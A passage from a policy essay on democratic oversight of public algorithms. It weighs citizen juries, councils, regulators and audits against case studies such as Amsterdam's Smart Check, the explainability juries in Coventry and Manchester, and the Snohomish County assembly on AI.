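| Access to documents | Can withhold approval until a department reports | Subpoenas and audits | Can order disclosure in a lawsuit | Depends on its organisers and witnesses |
| Staff | Permanent | Permanent and specialised | Permanent | Facilitators for a few days |
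| Review of reasons | Courts can check that it stayed within its powers | Courts can examine its rules and the reasons for them | A higher court can hear an appeal | Usually none for an advisory verdict |
| Removal by voters | Direct | Indirect, through those who appoint its members | Indirect in most systems | None |

No single body has every advantage, which is a reason to combine several. An agency could get the evidence and test the system, an elected council could decide whether to allow it, and a court could check that both had followed the law. Legislators could also give a citizen jury subpoena powers and permanent staff, but the result would be much like a regulator whose members were chosen by lottery.

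### How much of this the law already requires

Existing law falls well short of this arrangement. Green found in 2022 that policies on government algorithms did not require public input and approval before use. Surveillance ordinances do require an elected body's approval, and they are still spreading. Austin's council passed one 10–0 on 23 April 2026, according to Y'ALL, City Hall (2026), an unofficial tracker of the council's decisions. These ordinances can also apply outside policing. In May 2026 a Cambridge council committee was due to review an impact report on a student data platform, according to the City of Cambridge's *The Public Safety Committee* (2026).

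A city could still use a welfare algorithm without its council's approval. An April 2018 draft of the City of Cambridge's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2018) exempted information that people knowingly submit to receive city services. Under such an exemption, a program like Smart Check could score much of what applicants put on their forms. The City of Cambridge's *Surveillance Use Policy* (2019) also lets the police obtain surveillance data from outside organisations without asking the council first.

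In Europe, the GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Amsterdam said that an employee made every decision, in which case the restriction did not apply to Smart Check. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is broader but leaves much of the detail to experts. Unver's *From technology to democracy* examines whether the Act's technical standards, voluntary codes and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems) can make up for a lack of democratic control. Neither law requires elected representatives to vote on a particular algorithm before an agency uses it.

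### What defenders of juries answer

Supporters of juries can point out that officials often want the systems they are supposed to judge. Aytac makes a similar complaint about letting politicians regulate social media. In Cambridge, the city manager and the police wanted to keep ShotSpotter, and the 2018 draft of the ordinance had put the city manager in charge of enforcing it. The council overruled them, but first it heard police evidence that journalists then had to correct. Jurors could have heard opposing witnesses on the same evidence, if the organisers had chosen those witnesses fairly.

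Elected bodies also pay little attention to technical rules. ShotSpotter arrived in 2014, and the council voted to end it more than seven years after adopting the ordinance. Voters choose councillors for their views on housing, schools and other issues, so few councillors will lose their seats over a false positive rate. Elections can still make a difference. Ayah Al-Zubi, the lead sponsor of the order against ShotSpotter, had joined the council only that January. Councils can also commit themselves to a later review. The Seattle City Council's *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills* (2025) reports that the council authorised a pilot of police cameras and required itself to evaluate the results in 2026 and 2027.

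Permanent bodies can also get their information too late. In March 2026 the Police Accountability Board in Berkeley, California, wrote to the city council about plans to put police cameras and drones on Flock's platform (Berkeley PAB, 2026). The board had received the main contract on the afternoon of 10 March, and in its letter of 18 March it said it had reviewed the contract only briefly. A jury could easily have the same problem, since it would depend on the same police department for the documents.

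Choosing jurors by lottery does protect against capture, since a company can spend years cultivating a regulator but not a jury that disbands within days. But the organisers can still steer a jury, so it would be most useful within Green's second stage. It could examine the agency's report and publicly advise on the trade-offs, and the councillors would then have to vote on the system and defend their decision to voters.

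## Can ordinary people judge an algorithmic system?

A citizen jury can advise an agency on its algorithm only if the jurors understand what they are judging. How hard that is depends on the task, and a review of an algorithmic system can involve three quite different ones:

- choosing an objective, such as whether a welfare program should look for errors in applications or for people who never claim what they are owed
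- weighing a trade-off, such as how many honest claimants an office may wrongly stop in order to catch more fraud
- detecting misbehaviour, such as noticing that a program wrongly flags applicants with children more often than others

Kasy's claim that citizens can judge algorithms is mainly about objectives, and setting the threshold for stopping a benefit claim involves a trade-off. Jurors can judge both objectives and trade-offs by relying on other people's measurements and arguing about what matters, but somebody has to do the measuring to detect misbehaviour. Five juries that met in Britain and Australia between 2018 and 2023 mostly weighed trade-offs or set conditions for using AI, and none had to find a fault in a working program.

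### Accuracy or an explanation

The Coventry and Manchester juries of 2019 are the best test of trade-offs, because two separate groups heard the same evidence and voted on identical choices. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The organisers chose 36 jurors from 451 applicants, and 32 of the 36 had come through a job website. They aimed for a mix of ages, ethnic groups and education levels like England's. They also matched the jurors' comfort with automated decisions to a national survey, so that neither enthusiasts nor sceptics would dominate. Three outsiders with no stake in the result checked the materials for bias.

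In each of the four scenarios, an organisation had to choose one of three programs. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which helped commission the juries, gives the accuracy figures in the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019):

- System A was 75% accurate and gave a full explanation, because anyone could trace its reasoning from start to finish.
- System B was 85% accurate, about as good as a human expert, and gave a partial explanation. Staff could learn which characteristics mattered but not how.
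- System C was 95% accurate and gave no explanation.

Out of 1,000 decisions, system A would get 250 wrong and system C only 50. Choosing C over A would therefore prevent 200 mistakes but leave all 1,000 people without a reason. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Scenario | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys with patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
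| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors cared most about a correct answer in the stroke and kidney transplant cases, because a wrong one could kill a patient or waste an organ. One juror pointed out that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors made the diagnosis. Another compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. Jurors still wanted a doctor to deliver the news and answer questions.

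In the other two scenarios, explanations were more useful because a rejected job applicant could improve and try again, and an offender could learn what to work on. Jurors also valued accuracy less here. They doubted that there was one best person for a job, and some doubted that a program could predict reoffending at all. Many wanted explanations so that people could find and challenge bias, though some thought a program might be less biased than a recruiter or a police officer.

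The jurors' answers are good evidence that lay people can weigh a trade-off. Jurors changed their answer with the situation, rather than simply favouring or rejecting AI, and gave reasons that fitted it. Some also questioned an objective without being asked. One complained that a recruitment program looking for a "high flyer" would overlook honesty and attitude. Jurors also noticed a real statistical problem without any special training. Hospitals have little data on how sicker patients would do with a new kidney, because only people who are well enough receive one.

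The two juries did not always agree. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors divided equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B. If all 36 had voted independently, chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. But people who spend a week together do not vote independently, and one persuasive argument can sway a whole jury. A city that relied on a single jury would not know whether another would have agreed.

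The votes on medicine are also less reliable than they look. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that in the health scenarios, a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity spoke for the people affected. The witnesses on recruitment and justice were people who might use such systems in their work. The ICO admits that jurors may have put too much trust in accuracy, because the organisers did not tell them how poorly some systems cope with new conditions. The questions may also have led jurors to think of the majority who would get a correct decision and forget the few who would not.

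The organisers made up the accuracy figures to give jurors a clear choice, so jurors never had to ask whether system C was right 95% of the time or whether its mistakes fell mostly on one group. According to HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a page about the project, an early worry was whether anyone would know if an unexplained AI started going wrong. The five days did not test whether jurors could detect such a failure.

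### What the regulator did with the verdicts

The British government had asked the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions. The two organisations called the work Project ExplAIn. In March 2019 they discussed the juries' findings at three meetings, one with data scientists, one with executives, and one with lawyers, consultants and data protection officers.

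Most participants thought the jurors' wishes were modest and achievable. Some executives said that organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse for not explaining decisions, and that the real obstacle was cost. This suggests that some organisations could pay for both accuracy and explanations, rather than having to choose between them as the jurors did. Van der Veer and colleagues also note that a simple model sometimes performs about as well as a complex one, in which case organisations don't have to trade accuracy for explanations.

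The ICO and the Turing Institute concluded that no single kind of explanation would suit every decision. They planned a list of explanation types for organisations to choose from, and named factors that should guide the choice, such as how urgent the decision is and whether the person can change the facts behind it. The second factor closely follows what the jurors had said about job applicants and offenders. Under the final guidance, organisations should be transparent and accountable, consider the context, and reflect on how their systems affect people.

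van der Veer and colleagues go further and argue that a legal right to an explanation in all circumstances might not be what citizens want. No juror thought that every AI decision needed one. But the jurors had to assume that explanations would make decisions less accurate, and nobody asked them to imagine being the patient with the wrong diagnosis. Their votes are a weak argument against such a right where an explanation costs only money. Most jurors also thought that an AI decision needed an explanation similar to a human one wherever a human would normally give one. By that standard, a welfare applicant should get reasons.

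### Setting conditions for using AI

In 2018 the RSA, a British charity, put a broader question to a jury of between 25 and 29 people from England and Wales: under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems? The jury met for four days between May and October and heard 24 witnesses, according to the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* (2019). The AI company DeepMind paid for the jury but did not design or run it.

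The jurors discussed some real systems as well as general trade-offs. One was HART, which Durham police used to predict whether people they had arrested would offend again. It sorted them into three risk groups using 34 characteristics, and those at moderate risk could join a four-month programme instead of facing prosecution. HART was 62% accurate. Jurors debated how accurate such a system should have to be, and worried that its use of postcodes would lead to bias.

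These were sensible concerns, but the 62% means little by itself. If 60% of the people arrested were at moderate risk, a program that put everyone in that group would be 60% accurate but useless. To judge HART, the jurors would have needed to know how well such a rule worked on the same people, and how well custody officers did without a program.

Some jurors raised questions about objectives and misbehaviour that they did not have to answer themselves. One asked who decides what a "top performer" is when a recruitment program looks for one. Another asked what would happen if a program learned in a way nobody had intended. The jurors asked for regular audits by independent outsiders, rather than proposing to find such faults themselves, and for staff training, a right of appeal and a person with the power to override the program's prediction.

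Facial recognition shows why they were right to want audits. The RSA cites the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which reported that about nine in ten of the people whom South Wales Police's system picked out were innocent. Anyone can understand that figure, but it exists only because someone counted the mistakes. People's views of these mistakes depend on whether they expect to be affected. In a separate workshop for young people from ethnic minorities, one participant said it was easy to accept 70% accuracy "if you're never at risk of being stopped and searched".

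Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, describe a citizens' jury on when health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. In February 2023 the organisers invited 6,000 randomly chosen households and selected 30 jurors from the 109 eligible people who replied. Jurors spent 15 days learning online, where they watched talks by four experts and sent in questions. They then met for three days in Sydney and wrote 15 recommendations in their own words. Each recommendation needed the support of at least 24 jurors, and all but two were unanimous.

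The jurors wanted an independent body to oversee a national charter for AI in health care. They said that an AI system should perform at least as well as current practice, that its developers should disclose its training data and flaws, and that monitoring and auditing should be compulsory. One juror opposed a rule that training data should always reflect Australia's diversity, because a specialised dataset might serve a minority group better. Someone just repeating what the experts said about bias would probably not have thought of that exception.

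This jury also weighed benefits against harms when it set conditions for using AI. Requiring AI to match current practice is a clear standard, but the jurors did not have to apply it to a product. They recognised that bias is hard to detect and define, which is a good reason to leave that work to auditors. All four experts were co-authors of the study, so it is hard to know how far the jurors reached these views by themselves.

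### How an expert can steer a jury

In *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022) examine their own influence on a jury they ran in summer 2019. Twelve people met for one day to draw up criteria for ethical, just and trusted data-driven systems. Kennedy and Jones acted as the experts, and Steedman ran the discussion.

In the morning, Kennedy presented five benefits and five risks. The last risk was that people defer to data-driven systems because they seem objective and scientific. Most of the questions that followed were about this risk. The jurors then added six criteria to their list, four of which came directly from this risk, including one that a human should always oversee the system. None of the six reached the top five when jurors ranked their criteria before lunch, but by the end of the day the need for "human fail-safes" was fifth on their final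 list.

One jury is not enough to show how much Kennedy influenced this result. The jurors might have asked for human oversight anyway, since it is a fairly obvious safeguard and the RSA's jurors had wanted it too. A better test would give two similar juries the same ten points in different orders and compare their lists. Still, the day shows how much can depend on which risks an expert chooses to mention. Steedman also had influence, because she turned jurors' long or half-formed remarks into the short phrases that went on the list.

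The jury's criteria were too general to guide a developer, although choosing them was a little like choosing objectives. A developer could not tell from "transparency and accountability", which came first, what a program should predict. The jury therefore tested whether people can agree on broad principles, which is easier than choosing what a welfare program should look for.

In the afternoon, Jones had 20 minutes to explain five ways of managing personal data. Jurors ranked opting out of data collection first and personal data stores, which people control themselves, second. Companies' existing terms of service came third, although they had been by far the least popular option in a national survey by the same researchers. Giving responsibility to an independent person, an organisation or a public body, which is close to a data trust, came fourth, and data collectives came last. Kennedy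 and colleagues think the discussion led jurors to doubt whether the newer models would work in practice. Twelve people are too few to show what the public thinks of data trusts, but supporters should expect questions about cost and practicality once people look at one closely.

### Novices and a real scoring program

None of these juries took a test on how a particular program worked. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of understanding in interviews with 43 people who had no technical knowledge of AI. The study used a program that Austria's public employment agency had commissioned to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The agency put it on hold in 2021 after privacy objections, before using it on real cases.

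The program used logistic regression, a method that gives each characteristic a weight, adds up the weights and turns the total into a probability. Participants received explanations on paper and could ask for more, up to 36 in all. These covered the data, the calculation, how staff would use the score, and why the agency wanted it. Twelve people worked alone and 31 in eight groups. They answered four questions about Harald, an invented job-seeker: whether he could correct his data, which of three bands his score fell into, what support he would get, and whether he could appeal.

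People who worked alone averaged about 3.2 correct answers out of four, compared with about 2.2 for those in groups and about 1.7 expected from guessing. People working alone often calculated Harald's exact score, but none of the groups did.

This result is weak evidence against juries, which also work in groups, because the comparison was unfair. People working alone had 20 minutes for the questions, while groups had 15. All but one of the people working alone had been to university, compared with about half of the group members. Results also varied widely between groups. Five people who worked at a job-training service all got every answer right, although they guessed the band from rough weights. The eight people in the two groups of job-seekers averaged 1.5, no better than guessing. One of them gave up, saying "I'm too stupid for that", and another compared the explanations to letters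 from a court. The program would have scored people like them, so a jury that included them would need much clearer material.

Groups did better at interpreting what they read. One sheet compared two job-seekers. The program gave a 30% chance of getting a job to a woman with a degree who would be looking for work in IT, and a 52% chance to a male cleaner with only compulsory schooling. A group of employment service staff found this strange and noticed that the woman also lost points for the district she lived in.

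This is the closest any of these studies came to testing detection. People with no technical training could recognise a suspicious result when shown the right comparison, but the researchers had chosen that comparison for them. Two cases also cannot show whether the program was inaccurate or had correctly predicted how employers would treat the woman. Answering that would take records of what happened to many job-seekers.

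Schmude and colleagues recommend combining individual and group work, since people concentrated better alone but missed hearing other views. A jury could easily do both. The Australian jurors, for example, watched the experts' talks online before meeting in person.

### Tao's objections

In *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, a review of Kasy's book, Tao (2026) argues that knowing an algorithm's objective is not always enough to know what it does. A program trained to predict exam results, for example, may rely on hidden proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for family income, or on coincidences in the data. Publishing everything about the program may not help, because a neural network can have billions of parameters and no explanation that a person could follow.

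The unexpected bias in Smart Check's pilot supports this objection. But a jury can learn what a program does without understanding how it works. An auditor can run the program on thousands of past cases, compare its mistakes across groups, or change one characteristic at a time to see whether the result changes. If the auditor reports that the program flags honest parents more often than other honest applicants, jurors can discuss whether the gap is acceptable.

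Audits find only what the auditor looks for. Amsterdam's tests missed the applicants with children because nobody thought to check them. Jurors could help by suggesting groups to compare, since some will know from experience who has trouble with a welfare office. They would still need a statistician to interpret the results. If an auditor tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, on average one will appear to be treated unfairly even when the program treats everyone alike.

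An audit also describes a program at only one moment. A jury that had approved Smart Check's corrected model would have disbanded before the pilot showed a new bias. Audits therefore answer this objection only if they continue after launch and somebody has the power to act on their findings.

Technical witnesses help less. Opposing experts can expose a weak claim, and a jury could have asked both the journalists and the city whether Smart Check did better than caseworkers. But questioning cannot reveal a fault that neither side has tested for, and an expert can shift a jury's attention, as Kennedy did. Witnesses would be most useful for explaining an audit and arguing about its limits.

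Tao also objects that Kasy writes mainly about predictive AI and says little about generative AI, which produces text, images and conversation. Generative systems can fill public debate with persuasive text, personalised misinformation and artificial social contact, which could change what people believe before anyone asks them to deliberate. The evidence from juries has a similar gap, because jurors in Coventry and Manchester compared programs that each had a single accuracy figure, and no such figure could sum up a chatbot that answers questions on every subject.

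Audits are little help here, because measuring how often a chatbot gives false answers does nothing for people who already believe them. A jury room offers more protection, because jurors meet face to face, can question witnesses, and have time to check what they thought they knew. The protection is weaker when jurors do much of the work at home. The RSA's jurors had a break of over four months before their last session, and the Australians spent most of their time online. Landemore suggests using AI to run or summarise discussions, but organisers who do this would also have to make sure that it did not distort what jurors said.

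Elections and council debates have even less protection from generative AI, so this objection also supports using juries. But a jury protects only its own members, and other residents who form their views in a distorted debate may reject the verdict however well the jurors reasoned.

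## Whom jurors represent and whether their verdicts bind

Residents may reject even a well-reasoned verdict if nobody like them helped reach it. When a program scores welfare claims, claimants have the most at stake, but a jury that matches the whole population may include none of them.

### The chance of seating a claimant

Suppose that 5% of a city's residents claim a benefit, and that organisers draw a jury of 20 at random. Each seat has a 95% chance of going to someone who does not claim it. The chance that all 20 seats do is:

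0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

The jury has a 38% chance of including exactly one claimant, a 19% chance of including two, and about an 8% chance of including three or more.

The table gives the chance of a jury with no claimants, assuming that claimants are as willing to serve as everyone else. But people in poor health or with bad memories of the welfare office may be less likely to volunteer.

| Jury members | If claimants volunteer as often as others | If they volunteer half as often |
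|---|---|---|
| 9 | 63% | 79% |
| 20 | 36% | 59% |
| 50 | 8% | 27% |
| 90 | 1% | 10% |

The table includes a row for nine members because juries lose members over time. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, describe a jury in Brussels for which organisers selected 20 people. Fourteen came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the last.

Even fewer people have experienced a program's mistakes. If one claimant in ten has been wrongly investigated, those people make up 0.5% of residents, and a random jury of 20 has a 90% chance of including none of them.

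Organisers can match the jury on benefit claims as well as on age and sex, so that claimants' presence does not depend on luck, but 5% of 20 seats is only one seat. That juror would have to speak for every claimant in the city, and might not want 19 strangers to know about the benefit. The juror's vote would also carry little weight, because under the 80% rule that newDemocracy recommends, it takes five dissenters to block a recommendation on a jury of 20.

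Jurors can care about people unlike themselves. Those in Coventry and Manchester thought carefully about what an offender would want to know after a computer program had turned him down for rehabilitation. Who the jurors were would matter more if they had to judge how bad a harm is, as they would when setting the threshold for a fraud score. Twenty people who have never depended on a benefit could easily underestimate how much a stopped payment harms a family.

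### What the remedies cost

Organisers can oversample affected people, giving them more seats than their share of the population. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The rule of trust* (2022) reports on two British juries, with 50 members in all, that discussed the use of data during the COVID-19 pandemic, including the risk-scoring algorithms that health services used to identify clinically vulnerable people. The institute recruited extra members who said they were clinically vulnerable.

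Oversampling can change the verdict. Suppose organisers give claimants five of the 20 seats, enough to block a recommendation under the 80% rule. All five oppose a fraud score, and the other 15 jurors support it by nine votes to six. On a simple majority, the jury rejects the score by 11 to nine. With only one claimant and the same 60% support among the other jurors, it would have approved the score by about 11 to nine. Officials who wanted the program could then blame the extra seats. Publishing how each group voted would show where the difference came from, but it would also reveal each claimant's vote if all five voted the same way.

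A jury could instead consist entirely of affected people. Amsterdam's Participation Council was a standing body of this kind, and it objected to Smart Check long before the city stopped it. But officials can treat such a body as an interest group, and its members might give too little weight to fraud. A jury with no claimants is not neutral either, since most of its members pay taxes that fund the benefit and none risks a wrongful investigation.

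Recruiting in particular neighbourhoods is a looser version of the same idea. Manchester Metropolitan University ran roadshows about AI in Salford and Stockport from July 2022 and recruited nine people there for a panel. After two days of training, the panel held four sessions to question businesses and researchers about their AI products and ideas. Roadshows may reach people who would ignore an official letter, but attendees choose to come, so the panel cannot claim to represent the area.

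The third option is to select jurors at random and call affected people as witnesses. This protects the balance of votes, but witnesses leave before the jury decides, and the organisers choose whose story the jurors hear. The Coventry and Manchester juries, for example, heard from a kidney patient but not from any rejected job applicants.

In *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society* (2022), a study by the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, Hintz, Dencik and colleagues say that organisers have to balance recruiting a cross-section of society against hearing from marginalised people. For a fraud score, oversampling marginalised people seems the best compromise as long as the verdict is advisory, because elected councillors can see how the jurors split and decide for themselves. If the verdict were binding, the number of extra seats could decide the outcome, giving whoever set that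 number a great deal of power.

### Who asked for the verdict

Five deliberations held since 2021 show what happens to the conclusions. All five were advisory.

| Deliberation | Convener | Members | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British juries on pandemic data, 2021 | A research institute with academic partners | 50, in two juries | One week online | Seven principles and three red lines |
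| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | A non-profit group | 11 | Four days | Recommendations on AI |
| Irish jury on AI in health care, 2024 | A platform for patient groups, scientists and industry | 24 | September to December | 25 recommendations |
| Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, 2026 | A university | 99 | One day | Proposals to the Scottish and British governments |
| Snohomish County civic assembly, United States, 2026 | A non-profit group, with the county council's support | 40 selected, 29 at the final vote | Three weekends | 35 recommendations |

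Snohomish County was the only case where the body that would have to act on the recommendations had voted in advance to support the process. Elsewhere, the organisers had to find someone in power willing to consider the recommendations.

The pandemic juries met in July 2021, while ministers were signalling support for vaccine passports and health officials were considering whether to pause a plan to collect patient records from family doctors. The Ada Lovelace Institute published its report a year later, too late for the choices officials faced that summer. The institute wrote the seven principles itself, combining themes from the jurors' discussions with academic ideas about good governance that an expert had presented to them. The jurors' own red lines were more specific, including that technologies should not be used to "surveil, influence, profile or predict the behaviour of individuals"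 in a pandemic. Applied literally to welfare, that red line would rule out Smart Check.

The People's Panel followed the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and the public events around it. According to JRF's *Let's give people power over AI*, the Sortition Foundation, which runs civic lotteries, selected the members at random to reflect the country's diversity. The panel made recommendations and reviewed how well the events had represented the public's concerns. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023) quotes praise from Antony Walker, the deputy head of the technology trade body techUK, who said that "we haven't heard enough from the people", but his comment did not commit anyone to the panel's recommendations.

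Ireland's jury made much more specific requests. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, the jurors wanted a statutory regulator that could license users of AI in health care, monitor them and impose penalties. They also wanted a separate commissioner to handle public complaints, and contingency plans for when AI systems fail. They put their case to the ministers for health and enterprise in an open letter. The chief clinical information officer of Ireland's health service welcomed their emphasis on people, but he also sat on the panel that oversaw the jury, so his reaction is little indication of what ministers would do.

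The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes the Edinburgh event as a "stakeholder assembly" of people from government, the National Health Service, finance, universities and civic groups, as well as the wider public. It was not a citizens' assembly, but its report asks the British government to set up a permanent one on AI. The report also proposes that private companies should get access to Scottish health service data only if they meet a legal test of public benefit. Those ideas may be good, but they come largely from people who already have some influence, so they are weak evidence of what a randomly selected group would want.

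Several of these groups asked for a permanent institution. The Irish jurors wanted a regulator, the pandemic jurors wanted an independent body that included members of the public, and the assembly in Snohomish County proposed an oversight board. The earlier juries in Britain and Australia had also asked for independent audits and oversight. People who spend several days on the subject seem to conclude that oversight must continue after their jury ends, which supports Bunnell's case for a permanent agency.

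### Snohomish County

Snohomish County, Washington, has more than 870,000 residents. In July 2025, its council voted 3–1 to use a civic assembly to help write rules for the county's own use of AI, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the assembly.

The organisers posted 15,000 recruitment letters to randomly chosen addresses, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written in partnership with the procurement company Civic Marketplace, adds that they delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. Hand delivery is a cheap way to find more welfare claimants without reserving seats for them. Members received $500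 and childcare. Even so, only 32 of the 40 people selected came on the first day, and 29 took part in the final vote.

Members learned that the county was already using licence plate readers, Microsoft Copilot and a program that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that one member, looking at the list, asked why they were there at all. They could not ask the staff who ran the systems, because the county executive kept employees away, saying that this protected the assembly's independence. Councilmember Nate Nehring had recommended sending some. The speakers did include people from technology companies, among them the head of Civic Marketplace. Keeping the assembly independent in this way meant that members heard from businesses that work with governments but not from the officials whose work they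 were writing rules for.

A recommendation needed 80% support to pass. The one unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. Others would require the county to tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, and to audit each system on a schedule based on its risk. Another would require an employee to check by hand any algorithmic outcome that harms a resident, and to offer an appeal. The check may achieve little, given Green's finding that people are poor at catching a program's mistakes, but the appeal would let someone whose benefit was wrongly reduced contest the decision.

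The 80% rule also removed a recommendation on one of the most disputed subjects. A proposal that the county use AI to help employees, not to replace whole departments or types of job, got 79%. If all 29 members voted, it was one vote short of the 24 it needed. A high threshold makes the surviving recommendations harder for a council to dismiss, but it also removes the contested choices on which councillors may most need advice. The final report did list the proposals that had majority support but fell short of 80%.

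One group proposed that the county be required to give up any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, and some members thought the limit should be closer to 5%. Such a rule would give audits consequences, but a single error rate is a poor test. If 3% of welfare applications are fraudulent, as Amsterdam's Participation Council believed, a program that never flags anyone would be wrong only 3% of the time and would pass under either limit. A program could also meet the limit overall while making most of its mistakes about one group of applicants. Separate limits on wrongful flags and missed frauds, checked for each group of applicants, would work better.

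It is not clear whether the county has adopted any of the recommendations. The organisers said the council had promised to receive them formally. The Herald expected a fuller response explaining which proposals the council would and would not implement, and why. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* also says the council had agreed to respond. In June, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) quoted Councilmember Jared Mead as hoping to pass as many of the recommendations as possible, though probably not all. Mead said it would be a disappointment if the council just filed them away.

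*Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council recognised the assembly's work in July. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a notice for a discussion on 2 November at which both councillors were due to speak, describes what the assembly approved but does not mention the county adopting any of it. Five months is not long for local legislation, which requires public hearings. Still, some assembly members had feared that the council would not take them seriously, and by November there was no sign of a new rule to reassure them.

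Counting adopted recommendations is not enough either, because the council could adopt 30 of the 35, including every rule about disclosure, but reject the oversight board. Nobody independent would then check whether staff followed the rules.

### What jurors may not ask

Members in Snohomish also complained about the scope. Jessica Rhodes, who works in an elementary school, said that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. The organisers replied that they had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others had to write their own environmental proposals outside the sessions, and after some argument the facilitators included them in an appendix, separate from the main list.

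The Brussels jury had much tighter limits. Pop Stefanija and Heyman wanted residents' views on an AI system that would decide who gets electricity during shortages. An outside organisation recruited 100 volunteers through online and street campaigns and selected the jury from them. The jurors met for three eight-hour sessions. The researchers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should be used for this at all, because their project was about AI and a jury that rejected it would have left them with little to study.

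In a questionnaire after a session, one juror wrote that the process was biased in many ways, mainly because there was "no debate about if AI is necessary". Pop Stefanija and Heyman accept the criticism and say that the instruction was not neutral. They also invited only two expert witnesses, a computer scientist and a legal scholar. People from local energy-sharing groups could in principle have spoken too, but the researchers did not include them because of logistics and their own assumptions about expertise.

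The researchers also had no definite answers when jurors repeatedly asked what data the system would use and how it would reach decisions, because it did not exist yet. The jury produced a list of households to prioritise and seven guiding principles, including that the system must guarantee everyone's primary needs. That principle is hard to dispute, but it gives no help when there is too little power to meet everyone's needs, which is when the system would have to choose. Pop Stefanija and Heyman found it ironic that the jury's principles looked so much like the abstract ones that experts usually write.

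This was one small jury considering an imaginary system, so it cannot show how often organisers narrow the question. It is useful mainly because the researchers admitted something that is hard to see from outside. Anyone who read only the seven principles would assume that Brussels residents were content for AI to ration their electricity, but nobody had properly asked them.

Brussels and Snohomish also show how much timing matters. The Brussels jurors met so early that there was nothing concrete to judge, while the members in Snohomish met after the county had begun using many of its tools. A jury is most likely to change something if it meets after an agency has written a detailed proposal but before the agency has signed a contract. Hintz and colleagues similarly see the purchase of a system as a good moment to involve the public.

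### Whether juries excuse decisions already made

Most systems never come before the public. Hintz and colleagues studied how British local authorities used risk-based verification, in which software scores benefit claims so that staff can check the riskier ones more closely. Authorities rarely consulted residents or civic groups, and there was near consensus that they did not need to. Yet these systems are much like Smart Check. Private companies owned the algorithms, and there were doubts about how accurate they were.

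Facial recognition got somewhat more public attention. Hintz and colleagues found that South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police made some effort to inform people but gave their views no meaningful part in policy. Scotland discussed the technology more thoroughly and was more cautious, and its biometrics commissioner appears to have a mandate to involve the public. The difference suggests that the public's chances to take part depend heavily on whether an institution has the job of creating them.

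Where authorities do hold a jury, critics worry about "participation-washing", consulting the public to make a decision look democratic after settling its important parts. Hintz and colleagues think juries with narrow agendas run this risk. They also found that participation often had the most direct effect when it had a narrow policy focus. The British data protection regulator's juries fit that pattern. A narrow question makes it easier for an authority to act on the answer, but also to keep the main decision to itself.

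The cases here partly support the charge. In Brussels, the researchers had ruled out the most important question in advance, and in Snohomish the county had already chosen its tools. Neither looks like a deliberate attempt to mislead. Mead admitted that most elected officials, himself included, had little idea how government was using AI, which is a good reason to hold an assembly. But a jury can lend support to a decision even when everyone involved means well. A mayor who wanted to keep a fraud score could truthfully say that 20 residents had discussed it and asked only for better explanations, without mentioning that they hadn't been allowed to reject it.

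Supporters reply that an authority could accept a duty to respond by a fixed date, like the duty in Healthcare Improvement Scotland's guidance. This would make it harder for the authority to praise a jury and then forget its verdict. The duty would not have stopped Smart Check, because Amsterdam could have met it by saying it hoped to investigate fewer innocent people. A duty to respond works best when somebody else, such as a council or a court, can act on a bad answer.

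None of the five deliberations had a binding mandate, and neither did the earlier juries in Britain and Australia, so none of them could have stopped a system. Hintz and colleagues conclude that mini-publics in general may open up debate but do not transfer the power to decide. Aytac's proposed boards would have that power over large platforms, but none exists yet. These cases therefore provide no evidence of how jurors would behave if their vote could shut down a program, or of whether a government would obey them.

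Making verdicts binding would not answer the charge if the authority still wrote the question. A binding verdict on which definition of fairness Smart Check should follow would only have obliged Amsterdam to do what it already wanted to do. Letting jurors answer that the city should not use the program would require almost nothing extra, and even an advisory jury could have that right.

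## What happened when data trusts were tried

A public data trust could give citizen juries a permanent institution to report to. The designers of a London pilot planned for this in 2019, while a sister company of Google was proposing a data trust for a new neighbourhood in Toronto. Neither trust took charge of any data. The plans are still useful because drafting them meant working out who would decide how to use the data, which gave the public and regulators a definite proposal to react to.

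### Parking spaces and a heating system

The London pilot was one of three that the Open Data Institute (ODI) ran with British government money between December 2018 and March 2019. Its partners were the Greater London Authority, which is the city-wide government, and the Royal Borough of Greenwich. Greenwich was already testing sensors under a European programme called Sharing Cities.

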